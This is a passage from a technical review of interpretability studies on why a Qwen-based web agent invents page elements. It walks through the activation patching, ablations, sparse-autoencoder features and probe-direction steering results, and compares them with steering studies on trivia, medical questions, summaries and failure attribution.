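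For the web agent, the equivalent check would exclude malformed outputs and count how often the rest name a plausible element that isn't on the page. Without that count, the single-component tests show only that these particular disturbances rarely reproduce the natural error, which is weak evidence that no single component causes it.

### Several components together

Aghzal and colleagues next changed several components at once, following ReDeEP's account that hallucinations in document-based answers occur when stored knowledge outweighs the supplied text. They tripled the output of some attention heads, which might carry information from the list, and halved the output of some feed-forward layers, which might add general expectations about websites. The fix rate is the share of hallucinated actions that become valid, and the break rate is the share of valid actions that become hallucinated.

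| Attention heads tripled | Feed-forward layers halved | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in layer 22 | 22, 23, 24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| All in layer 22 | None | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| All in layers 22 and 27 | None | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| Ten that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions | 22, 23, 24 | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| Ten with the largest effects in the noise test | 22, 23, 24 | 4.5% | 4.6% |
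| Ten with the largest effects in the noise test | 13, 15, 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% |

(The paper is inconsistent about the third row. Its summary of results lists layers 22 to 24 as halved, while its full list of configurations shows no change to the feed-forward layers.)

The first row is the best of more than 40 configurations. If the same rates held for all 2,071 actions in the dataset, the intervention would correct about 60 of the 675 hallucinations and create about 33 new ones, reducing the total by only 4%. Valid actions are about twice as common as hallucinated ones, so even a low break rate creates many new hallucinations. Adding the heads of layer 27 would correct about 40 hallucinations and create about 385. The change to layer 27 may do so much harm because it is the last layer, so no later layer can compensate.

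Aghzal and colleagues argue that if the computation were localised in these components, adjusting them would have produced consistent improvements. But scaling a component's output can't correct the information it carries about the page. If a head attends to the wrong entry in the list, tripling its output only strengthens the wrong information. That head could be the sole cause of the error, and still no multiplier would fix it.

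How the heads were chosen also matters. The noise test found heads that the model needs to write a valid value, but these aren't necessarily the heads that behave differently when it fails. Heads chosen by comparing attention in hallucinated and valid actions did somewhat better, and the largest attention differences were in layer 22. A search that started from the failures might do better still.

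Two studies of tool calling suggest that an error can have a local cause at one level of description even if it has none at another. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* looked for the components that make Qwen3-8B call a tool when the request says "write" and reply in text when it says "discuss". Restoring the outputs of 18 components chosen by a search algorithm recovered the whole effect of the changed verb, but restoring 18 random components recovered 98% of it, so the decision looks thoroughly distributed across components. In the earlier patching result, however, restoring a single activation at layer 24 brought back every tool call, which was not guaranteed with 12 layers still to run. The two findings are compatible because the residual stream is a sum, so many components can each contribute a little to a vector that then determines the decision.

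The web agent may be similar. Steering a single token's activation along a probe direction corrected 85% of the hallucinated actions tested, which suggests that a compact point of intervention exists. But this result doesn't show where the errors came from.

The other study, *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026), examined cases in which agents chose the wrong tool from a list. In 80% of them, the model attended most to the definition of the correct tool, compared with 21% by chance. Moving or duplicating that definition in the prompt corrected at most 23% of the failures, while interventions on how the model turned what it had read into a choice corrected 59 to 91%. Chen concludes that the model usually finds the right tool but fails at the later stage of picking it.

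The same measurement on the web agent could show whether it attends to the "Shop" link before it writes "Search". The result would be harder to interpret, because a web page may offer several reasonable actions, while each of Chen's requests had a known correct tool. Attention to an entry also doesn't prove that the model used it.

### Which part of the prompt supports "Search"

For the patching experiment, Aghzal and colleagues used only cases where the agent had written "Search" at the start of the selector's value. They added noise to one of three spans: the start of the selector, the task description, or the action list. Then they restored the clean activations one at a time, at different layers and token positions, and measured how much of the probability of "Search" came back. The table shows the probability after corruption and the largest recovery for each kind of activation.

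| | Selector start | Task description | Action list |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*(Search) after corruption | 0.682 | 0.672 | 0.325 |
| Recovery from residual stream | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.360 |
| Recovery from attention output | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.075 |
| Recovery from feed-forward output | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.067 |

Patching the residual stream at layer 27 and position "offset 0" gave by far the largest recovery, 0.360. The paper does not define offset 0, but it must be the position from which the model predicts "Search", because layer 27 is the last layer and no later layer could carry information to that position from another one.

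We can confirm this from the numbers. Restoring the last vector always brings back the clean probability, as in the Eiffel Tower example. The sum is 0.325 + 0.360 = 0.685 for the action list and 0.672 + 0.012 = 0.684 for the task description, where the largest recovery was at the same layer and position. The paper does not report the clean probability, but both sums put it at about 0.685.

The patch therefore recovers the entire loss of 0.360, as it was guaranteed to do. The recovery would have been just as complete if the model had settled on "Search" at layer 5 or at layer 25, so it does not show where the error arises. Wu and colleagues saw a similar rise in Gemma 3 4B when they replaced the last prompt token's vector for a tool request with the one for a greeting. The average effect grew from 3.4 logits at layer 15 to 10.7 at layer 33, the last layer. They point out that the residual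 stream includes everything that earlier layers have added.

The drop caused by the corruption is more informative. Noise in the action list cut the probability of "Search" by more than half, while noise in the other two spans cut it by about 0.01 or less. This is a little surprising, because the error looks like a failure to use the list. If the model had ignored the list and relied on what websites usually contain, corrupting the list should have made no difference. Perhaps the model infers the type of site from the list, and then infers that the site has a search box.

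Another possible explanation is that the list is much longer than the other two spans. Noise in many tokens may disturb the model more than noise in a few, whatever those tokens contain. Corrupting an equally long part of the page description would test this, but the paper reports no such control. Replacing the list with a real one from another page would avoid the unnatural states that noise can cause.

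The small effect of the task description is also hard to interpret. If the model has already written a thought about searching for a car, it no longer needs the original task to produce "Search". The researchers did not corrupt the thought, although it is an obvious possible source of the word.

The attention and feed-forward results are the most useful for locating the computation, because the patching method doesn't guarantee them. Restoring the attention output at layer 22 recovered 0.075, or 21% of the loss, and restoring the feed-forward output at layer 21 recovered 0.067, or 19%. For a single layer, 21% is a lot. In Meng and colleagues' original experiment on factual sentences, restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, and restoring ten feed-forward layers together recovered about 35% of the loss. Aghzal and colleagues consider their own figures low and take them as a sign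 that the information is spread across components. The two experiments used different models and kinds of noise, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that inventing a search field is more distributed than recalling a fact.

Layer 22's attention output recovered the most in this experiment, its heads also differed most between hallucinated and valid actions, and tripling those heads gave the best joint intervention. These results are not fully consistent, because layer 22's attention made the invented "Search" more likely in the patching experiment, while tripling its heads made some actions valid. The layer may carry information from the list in both cases, with some heads supporting the right entry and others supporting the generic guess. Patching the heads separately could test this, since the patching results cover only whole layers.

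### When the history contains the same answer

The model can get a valid action from the history in the prompt as well as from the action list, because the history includes the selectors from earlier steps. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier in the run. When Aghzal and colleagues added noise to the list, the model generally changed its choice only if the list was its sole source for the value. Otherwise, it could copy the value from the history.

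They count this as a failure of localisation because the responsible part of the prompt varies from case to case. This variation is an obstacle to any method that averages over many examples. Suppose half of the steps depend entirely on the list and the other half entirely on the history. Corrupting the list would remove about half of the average effect, so the computation would seem to be spread over two places even though each step has a single source.

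Sorting the cases first would solve much of this problem. When the researchers grouped valid steps by where the value appeared, a clear pattern replaced the muddled average. Cases where two sources can each supply the answer are harder, because researchers have to corrupt both at once.

The invented actions may need the same treatment. If an agent tries the same missing search field twice, the second attempt might be copied from the first and so have a quite different cause inside the model. The experiment on the history covered only valid steps, and the patching experiment did not separate first attempts at "Search" from repeats. If there were many repeats, they could explain some of the probability of "Search" that remained after the researchers corrupted the list.

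### Comparing a valid run with a hallucinating one

Aghzal and colleagues could not patch activations from a valid run into a hallucinating one because the runs they had collected differed in too many ways. They tried to create matching runs by taking a step where the agent had chosen a valid action, deleting that action from the list, and running the model again.

The agent invented an action in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, it chose something else from the list, as a good agent should. The two runs also diverged quickly. They chose the same selector 28.1% of the time at the next step, 22.2% one step later and 27.3% the step after that. At the first of these steps, the word overlap between their pages (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both pages) was 0.52.

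Aghzal and colleagues conclude that removing an action does not reliably produce the contrast that patching needs, and that the two runs cannot be compared after a single step. The 38% is less of a problem than it sounds, because patching doesn't require every altered prompt to change the outcome. Researchers can keep only the pairs in which it does, which is how the study of "write" and "discuss" selected its 500 pairs. If the web agent's deletions all came at the start of a run, as the paper's description suggests, 300 runs could provide at most about 114 usable pairs. Zhang and Nanda's comparison of patching methods used 145. Selecting pairs narrows the conclusion to pages on which deleting one action leads to an invented action, and these pages may not be typical.

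Patching is still possible at the first step, even though the runs diverge later. The two prompts at that step have the same task, page and history, and differ only in one entry of the list. Replacing that entry instead of deleting it would keep the later tokens aligned.

The divergence matters if the aim is to explain a failure that develops over several steps. Even then, 28.1% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two unaltered runs agree. In Bellam's coding experiments, 27 of 485 tasks gave different results in two runs of the same agent, even though the software always picked the most probable token. Live websites also change between runs. Running the web agent twice on the same page, with nothing removed, would show how much of the divergence came from the deleted action. Researchers could also save the pages and give both runs the same history, which would restore a stable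 baseline but make the test somewhat less realistic.

Two other studies have built matched prompts for agents. One keeps several hundred tokens of instructions and tool descriptions fixed and changes a single verb between "write" and "discuss". In the other, Bellam altered the line of search results that showed the agent the right code, then patched activations between the original and altered versions. The patching passed a preset reliability test in three Qwen models and failed it in two Gemma models. Both studies had easier targets than an invented page element, because in the first the researcher can tell from a single token whether the model will call a tool, and in the second the researcher knows which line contains the answer.

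Patching may not change the agent's behaviour even when the two trajectories are well matched. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) used 80 pairs of trajectories that called the same tools at first but differed in which calls depended on one another. Moving activations from one trajectory to the other slightly shifted a probe's reading of these dependencies but changed none of the next tool calls. The patched activations contained information about the dependencies, but the model evidently did not use it there to choose its next call.

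### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Patching tests activations and components that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a few active features chosen from many, might instead reveal a feature for something like "wants a search box". Aghzal and colleagues used one that other researchers had trained for this model. It has 131,072 features, of which 64 are active for each token.

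Aghzal and colleagues applied the autoencoder at layer 27 and recorded each feature's highest activation in each example. They averaged these values separately for hallucinated and valid actions, took the ten features with the largest differences, and looked up the token that each feature most promotes. Most of the tokens had nothing to do with searching or with the invented elements. The researchers suggest that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may lack features for concepts that arise only when a model acts in an environment.

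This is plausible, but the experiment tests it only weakly. The researchers chose layer 27, the last layer, because it had the largest recovery in the patching experiment, but that recovery was guaranteed. By that layer, the model has mostly finished choosing its next token, so features for a plan or for what the page contains may be clearer in earlier layers.

The paper also describes the location as the action list in the main text but as the start of the selector's value in the appendix. At the start of the value, the model is about to write "Search", so a feature that promotes this word should be fairly easy to find. Within the action list, the model is processing one entry after another, and there is no particular reason for it to promote "Search". Taking the highest activation over a whole list also favours long lists, because more tokens give each feature more chances to be strongly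 active. Some of the ten features could therefore reflect the length of the page's list.

The search also covered only ten features and labelled each by a single token, which can be a poor guide to what a feature represents. The paper does not report how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the agent's activations. If the reconstruction was poor, the autoencoder may have left out the relevant information, and training a new one on agent trajectories might help. If it was good, the existing features might be enough, and the first step would be to repeat the analysis near layers 17 and 18, where the probes and steering worked best.

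## Does moving activations along a probe's direction correct the error?

Moving activations along a probe's direction often corrects the error in the web agent. Aghzal and colleagues built a fixed vector from a probe's weights and added it to the model's activations, which turned 85% of the invented actions they tested into actions from the list. It also turned 7% of the valid actions into invented ones. Adjusting attention heads and feed-forward layers had corrected at most 9%. But similar interventions on wrong answers to factual questions have mostly failed, including in Qwen2.5-7B, so moving activations along a direction that predicts an error does not always correct it.

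### From probe weights to a steering vector

A probe works on standardised numbers, *z*ⱼ = (*h*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ) / *s*ⱼ, but steering has to change the raw activation *h*. Raising *h*ⱼ by 1 changes the probe's logit by *w*ⱼ / *s*ⱼ, so the vector *w*/*s* points in the direction in which the logit rises fastest. A higher logit means a hallucination is more likely, and the researchers want the opposite. They therefore reverse the sign and divide by the length:

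*v* = −(*w*/*s*) / ‖*w*/*s*‖.

While the model runs, they replace *h* with *h* + α*v*. Since *v* has length 1, α is the size of the push.

The earlier two-number example had weights of 1.2 and −0.8, a logit of 1.30 and an error probability of 0.79. Suppose the two standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. Then *w*/*s* = (0.6, −1.6), which has a length of about 1.71, and *v* = (−0.35, 0.94). With α = 1, the logit falls by 1.71 to −0.41, and the probability falls to 0.40.

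The probe's score always falls, because the vector comes from the probe's weights. Whether the action changes depends on how later layers process the altered activation. The push can also produce activations that the model would never produce on its own. In the example, it moves the second number by 1.9 standard deviations and the first by only 0.2, because dividing by *s* gives more weight to numbers that normally vary little. A difference-of-means vector avoids this particular problem because it follows the actual difference between the average hallucinated activation and the average valid one.

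### What steering did to the web agent

Aghzal and colleagues tested six combinations of position and layer at five strengths. Each cell of the table shows the fix rate followed by the break rate, both in percent.

| Strength | End of prompt, layer 18 | End of prompt, layer 26 | Start of selector, layer 17 | Start of selector, layer 18 | Start of value, layer 18 | Start of value, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
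| α = 10 | 14.6 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 43.9 / 0.0 | 34.2 / 3.1 | 14.6 / 4.6 | 9.8 / 3.9 |
| α = 20 | 36.6 / 1.5 | 2.4 / 2.3 | 75.6 / 3.1 | 56.1 / 2.3 | 46.3 / 10.1 | 14.6 / 7.0 |
| α = 40 | 41.5 / 10.8 | 4.9 / 3.1 | 85.4 / 7.0 | 82.9 / 7.0 | 46.3 / 19.4 | 17.1 / 29.5 |
| α = 60 | 29.3 / 29.5 | 4.9 / 3.1 | 48.8 / 30.2 | 85.4 / 14.0 | 12.2 / 57.4 | 29.3 / 33.3 |
| α = 80 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 12.2 / 2.3 | 0.0 / 96.9 | 2.4 / 91.5 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 14.6 / 40.3 |

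The best result came from layer 17 at the start of the selector, with α = 40. The useful range is narrow. At α = 80, the same vector broke nearly every valid action and corrected no errors, and three other combinations did about as badly.

Steering worked best at a different place from where the probes best detected the error. The probes did very well at the start of the value, but steering there fixed at most 46.3% of the hallucinations. By that point, the model has often written part of the selector, so changing the next word may be too late to correct it. Steering at the end of the prompt has to influence the selector indirectly, because the model still has to write its thought and choose an action type. Steering at layer 26 had almost no effect there, probably because only one layer comes after it.

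Aghzal and colleagues report only percentages, but these match a sample of 41 hallucinated actions and about 129 valid ones. If those counts are right, the best vector fixed 35 of the 41, and the 95% intervals are roughly 72 to 93% for the fix rate and 4 to 13% for the break rate. The true fix rate may be a little lower than the reported 85.4%, because that is the highest of 30 results on the same cases. Aghzal and colleagues also don't say whether the probe was trained on any of the 41 actions.

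The researchers also report no control with random vectors of the same length. Random vectors would probably do much worse, because a valid selector has to match the list exactly, and a random disturbance strong enough to change most invented actions should also break many valid ones. But the model may assign lower probabilities to invented actions than to valid ones, which would make the invented ones easier to disturb. It gave "Search" a probability of about 0.69 in the patching experiment.

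### When steering would help in practice

An agent that steers at every step also steers the steps it would have got right. If a share *q* of its actions are normally hallucinated, the best vector corrects 0.854*q* and creates 0.070(1 − *q*) new errors. It therefore reduces the total only if

0.854*q* > 0.070(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.070 / 0.924 ≈ 7.6%.

At the web agent's rate of 32.6%, steering would cut hallucinations to about 9.5% of actions. In an agent that hallucinated 5% of the time, it would raise them to about 7.4%. This assumes steering would fix hallucinated actions and spoil correct ones at the same rates as in the web agent, which is a generous assumption for a different agent.

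The best strength also depends on how common hallucinations are. At α = 20, the same vector fixes 75.6% of hallucinated actions and breaks 3.1% of correct ones, so it reduces total errors when more than about 4% of actions are hallucinated. It leaves fewer errors than α = 40 when the original hallucination rate is below about 28%.

The harness could avoid the break rate by checking each action against the list and steering only after one fails. It could instead respond to a failed check by telling the model that its action was invalid and asking again, which doesn't require access to activations. Aghzal and colleagues don't compare the two.

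An error counts as "fixed" whenever the new action is on the list. In the CarMax example, clicking on a privacy policy would count as much as clicking on "Shop", and so would repeating an action that had already failed. The researchers don't report whether steered agents completed more tasks, so an 85% fix rate could mean either a large or a very small improvement in the agent's work.

By the start of the selector, the model has already chosen an action type. If it has chosen typing and the page has no text box, no selector can make the whole action valid. Either most of the tested errors began with an action type that some listed element allowed, or the check compared only the selectors. If it compared only the selectors, some of the "fixed" actions could be instructions to type into a link.

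### The same vector with a different list format

Aghzal and colleagues then tested the best vector in the numbered-list format, which had also reduced the probes' AUC. Compared with the original format, the fix rate fell from 43.9% to 19.4% at α = 10, from 75.6% to 41.9% at α = 20, and from 85.4% to 58.1% at α = 40. The break rate at α = 40 stayed at 7.0%.

These percentages match a sample of 31 hallucinated actions, of which 18 were fixed. With samples this small, the true fall in the fix rate at α = 40 could be from about 7 to 46 percentage points. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, especially since the rate fell at all three strengths.

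Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the direction is entangled with the format. But it can't be entirely specific to JSON, because it still fixed more than half of the errors in the new format. The vector may combine a general push towards copying from the list with a push towards the way a JSON selector begins, and the second push would be useless or harmful in the new format. Alternatively, the general push may work in both formats but need a different strength, since the fix rate in the new format was still rising quickly between α = 20 and α = 40.

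### No corrections on trivia questions

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) got a very different result. They tested seven models on 500 general knowledge questions from TriviaQA. For each model, they computed the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers, after compressing the activations to reduce noise. They added this vector at one layer, at the end of the prompt, with strengths of one, two and three standard deviations in both directions. None of the 42 combinations of model, strength and direction turned a single wrong answer into a right one.

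The table also shows how well their probes detected errors. The "best probe" column gives the highest AUC across the end of the prompt and the next four positions. Output confidence is the probability the model gave its own answer, adjusted for length.

| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | Best probe | Output confidence | Probe at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.619 |
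| Pythia-160M | 160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0.481 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.630 |

Confidence beat the probe in every model with at least 410 million parameters. (The paper's abstract gives gaps of 0.157 and 0.087 for the two largest models, but its results table gives 0.101 and 0.081.) Roy and colleagues argue that the probe is still useful because it can give a warning before the model writes anything, whereas confidence requires an answer. That early warning is weak, with an AUC of at most 0.663. In three models, the probe seemed to do better at the end of the prompt than four tokens later, but none of these differences survives a correction for testing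 seven models. (Roy and colleagues count Pythia-1.4B as an exception, but its p-value of 0.012 is above the 0.007 that the correction requires.)

A correction rate of exactly zero is odd. Qwen2.5-7B gave about 180 wrong answers, and for some of them the right answer must have been nearly as likely. Random sampling sometimes corrects a wrong answer without any steering, yet Roy and colleagues report zero corrections even with it. They don't report how often steering changed an answer, or whether the same code could steer some other behaviour. The vector may have been useless, the push may have been too weak, or the intervention may not have reached the model's output. It is easy to apply an ineffective push by accident. In the web agent, for example, the layer 26 vector at the end of the prompt fixed none of the hallucinations at α = 10 and broke none of the valid actions.

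### Is the right answer available to the model?

The most natural explanation for the conflict is that the web agent's prompt contains the right answer and a trivia question doesn't. A steering vector is the same for every input, so it can't supply a particular poet's birthplace if the model never learned it. It can only change how the model uses information it already has, such as the list of valid actions that the web agent needs to copy from.

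The scoring also favours the web agent. Any entry on the list counts as a correction for the agent, while a trivia question usually has only one right answer. If moving the activations makes both models switch from their first choice to another plausible option, the agent's new answer may well count as a correction, but the trivia model's usually won't.

Both studies used Qwen2.5-7B, so the model doesn't explain the gap. The steering position explains at most part of it. Roy and colleagues steered only at the end of the prompt, where the web agent's fix rate was 41.5% instead of 85.4%, but still well above zero. The quality of the direction may also matter. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got an AUC of 0.76 for the same Qwen model on trivia, before it had written anything, compared with 0.63 here. A probe that separates right from wrong answers so poorly may have found a poor direction.

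Summarising articles is an intermediate case because the facts are in the prompt but the output is ordinary text. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) uses an "observer" model that reads an article followed by a summary, regardless of who wrote the summary. A linear probe reads the observer's activation at the final full stop and predicts whether the last sentence contains anything that the article doesn't support. The probe's F1 was 0.99 on news from CNN and the Daily Mail. On short stories whose last sentence contradicted an earlier one, such as a bald man going for a haircut, its F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.66 for a measure of word overlap. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the false news sentences on request, and a recognisable style may have made them easier to detect.

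O'Neill and colleagues then used the same kind of direction to steer Gemma 2 2B while it wrote its own summaries. They added the vector once, at layer 10, as the model began to write. GPT-4.1 judged that 86% of the summaries contained unsupported claims when the model was steered towards hallucination at a strength of 60, compared with 35% when it was steered away at the same strength.

This supports the idea that steering works when the information is in the prompt. But the rate of repetition rose from under 5% at one extreme to 84% at the other. A summary that repeats a phrase has little room for invented facts, so much of the apparent improvement may come from text that nobody would want to read. When O'Neill and colleagues ran a version of the probe on a million passages of unrelated text, the passages with the lowest hallucination scores were full of repetition, which suggests that the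 direction may partly represent repetition.

The web agent could have a similar problem. In about half of its valid steps, it reused a value from earlier in the run. A vector that made it more likely to repeat earlier actions would raise the fix rate without helping with the task. Counting how many fixed actions were repeats would test this.

### When the information is available and steering still fails

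Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, shows that being able to decode information from a model's activations is not enough to correct its errors by steering them along a fixed direction. The experiments used medical exam questions that a model answers correctly in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. The model can evidently answer these questions, so one might have expected steering to help.

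In Liu's experiments, steering did not meaningfully improve accuracy. On Llama 3.1 8B, 29 steering set-ups produced almost no change over 1,273 questions. Nine set-ups on Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 percentage points. Unlike Roy and colleagues, Liu checked that the code worked by successfully using it to steer refusals. However, accuracy measures only the net effect, so steering could have corrected some answers and spoiled an equal number. The separate fix and break rates in the web-agent study are useful because they show both effects.

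Liu's explanation is that the direction overlaps with computation the model needs. About 88% of the vector for these errors was shared with a general direction separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Pushing along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Erasing the difference between correct and incorrect answers from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. The direction therefore affects the model's answers without correcting them. These errors also develop over hundreds of tokens of reasoning, whereas the researchers intervene on the web agent just before it writes its invented selector.

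Steering can also fail when the correct response is to decline to answer, which requires no facts. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. A linear probe separated these questions from real ones with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, though the strange names may have made this easy. But adding the difference-of-means direction made the model invent more answers.

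Galeone and colleagues had more success with directions taken from the model's output weights. Each token has a row in these weights, which gives the direction that makes the token more likely. They averaged the rows for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The". Adding the resulting direction to the activations cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. A second direction, built the same way from words used in refusals, was more powerful, but it was nearly perpendicular to both directions they had used for detection.

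They also tested the model's habit of always wrapping JSON in code markers when asked for it. One direction, again from the output weights, detected this habit and removed it from every answer, while none of 100 random directions affected it. Here the model already had the content and only had to present it differently. The web agent's error may be closer to this than to a missing fact, because the agent could correct itself by switching from a generic label to one in the prompt.

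Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the detecting and controlling directions doesn't predict whether steering will work. When they built the two directions independently, the angle was close to 90 degrees even for the formatting habit, which is easy to steer. Researchers therefore still have to try the intervention. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested seven ways of choosing a direction or training an intervention, including probe weights, differences of means and training directly for correct answers. All of them changed the outputs, but none consistently improved success on new questions. These tests were small, and one of the trained versions did no better than a random direction on 12 tasks.

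### Removing a direction instead of adding one

Adding a vector shows what a large push can do. It doesn't show that the model's ordinary errors depend on that direction. A more direct test is to remove the direction and see whether the behaviour disappears. The usual way is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

*h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*,

where *d* is the direction with length 1. The activation then has no component along *d*, while everything at a right angle to *d* stays the same.

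Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, ran this test on directions that separate true statements from false ones. Ghosh told models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models labeled 41 to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6% without it. The truth probes also gave more "true" readings for these beliefs.

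Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13%. If the answers had depended on those directions, removing them should have made the models reject the false beliefs again. A probe at the answer position correlated at 0.82 to 0.94 with the model's answers, but its direction accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect. A close match between a probe and the output is therefore weak evidence that the output depends on the probe's direction.

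However, the test can't show that the models ignore their own representation of truth, because several different directions can carry the same information. Galeone and colleagues found two nearly perpendicular directions that both separated real from invented things almost perfectly. Removing one could leave the other for the model to use. Ghosh is also less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. And a web agent that invents a search box is failing to follow its instructions, unlike a model that plays a scholar because it was told to.

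Aghzal and colleagues do not report a test that removes the error's component along the steering direction. At layer 17, they could replace each activation's component along that direction with the component's average over valid actions, without adding any further steering. If most invented actions disappeared, the error that occurs without steering would depend on that direction. If few disappeared, it would seem more likely that steering at α = 40 succeeds by overriding the error without acting on its cause.

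### Writing an internal guess into the answer

A fixed vector can't carry information about the particular case, but researchers can compute a different vector for each input. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for failure attribution. In this task, a model reads the transcript of a failed agent run and must name the earliest step that caused the failure.

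They first trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of each step and took the highest-scoring step as the probe's guess. Then they tried to get a better answer from the model itself with a method they call "grafting":

1. They find up to five "locator" heads, which are attention heads that tend to attend most to the faulty step in labelled training transcripts.
2. They find up to five "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number that the model normally gives as its answer.
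3. On a new transcript, each locator head votes for the step it attends to most.
4. They add a vector to the writer heads that makes the winning step's number more likely.

The vector for the fourth step comes from the output weights for the number 4, minus the average for the other possible numbers. The table shows the percentage of transcripts in which each method identified the right step. The short transcripts average 9 steps and the long ones 29. The prompting columns show the best of three prompting methods.

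| Model | Short: prompting | Short: probe | Short: grafting | Long: prompting | Long: probe | Long: grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.6 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3 | 47.6 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama 1B | 20.6 | 36.5 | 34.9 | 3.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3B | 22.2 | 46.0 | 34.9 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
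| Gemma 1B | 14.3 | 42.9 | 23.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 7.1 | 21.4 | 17.9 |

Grafting beat prompting in all 14 comparisons, but some of the differences are tiny. Judging by the percentages, there were 63 short and 28 long test transcripts, so Qwen 7B went from two correct answers to three on the long ones. Much larger closed models scored 43 to 52% on the short transcripts with prompting alone, about as good as the best probe on a small model.

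Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the faulty step that they fail to express. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the probes and the choice of locator heads both use labelled transcripts and prompting doesn't. If mistakes tend to occur at certain points in a run, or in a certain agent's turns, both methods could learn that pattern from the labels. A baseline that always named the most common faulty step would show how much this matters, but the researchers don't report one. They also trained probes at two sites in every layer and don't say whether they used the test transcripts to pick the best site.

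Grafting is also closer to replacing the model's answer than to repairing its reasoning. A strong enough push would make the model output whatever the locator heads voted for, which a few lines of code could report directly. Still, grafting can supply a specific answer, which a fixed steering vector can't.

A version for the web agent could find the list entry that certain attention heads attend to most and make its selector more likely. In Chen's study of tool choice, the model attended most to the right tool in 80% of the cases where it picked the wrong one, so attention could be quite informative here. Making the right output more likely would be harder than in failure attribution, where the answer is a single number. A selector can run to dozens of tokens, and many entries on a page begin with the same ones, so the intervention would have to keep the model on the chosen entry until the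 selector's last token.

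## What would a full mechanistic explanation of an agent's hallucination need?

Steering can correct an agent's hallucination of a search box without showing what normally causes it. A mechanistic explanation would have to identify the parts of the model that produce the error and describe what they compute. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three tests for such explanations: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The paper's own explanation of a much simpler behaviour failed the hardest of these tests.

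### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries out most of a simple procedure:

1. Find the names in the sentence.
2. Rule out any name that appears twice.
3. Copy the remaining name to the end.

They measured performance by *F*, the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, which was 3.56 for the whole model *M*. To test the circuit *C* alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar.

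A circuit *C* is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model *M*, meaning that |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small, where *F* measures performance. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still be only part of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two copies of the same mechanism and either one is enough. A researcher who finds one copy has a faithful circuit but has missed half of what the model does. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to behave alike even after the researcher removes the same components *K* from both:

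|*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| should be small for every subset *K* of the circuit.

In the example, removing the known copy leaves the circuit without a working copy, while the model can still use the other one. There are too many subsets to test them all. For the GPT-2 circuit, removing random subsets or whole groups of similar heads gave small differences between the circuit and the model, but a search for subsets that produce large differences found some of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original 3.56.

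Minimality requires each component to make a difference in at least one setting. Without this requirement, the whole model would count as a perfectly faithful and complete explanation. Every component of the circuit met the requirement, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

A smaller circuit, without the backup heads that take over when others fail, differed from the model by only 0.1, making it more faithful than the full circuit. But when the researchers removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, they found that the smaller circuit was clearly less complete, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the worse explanation.

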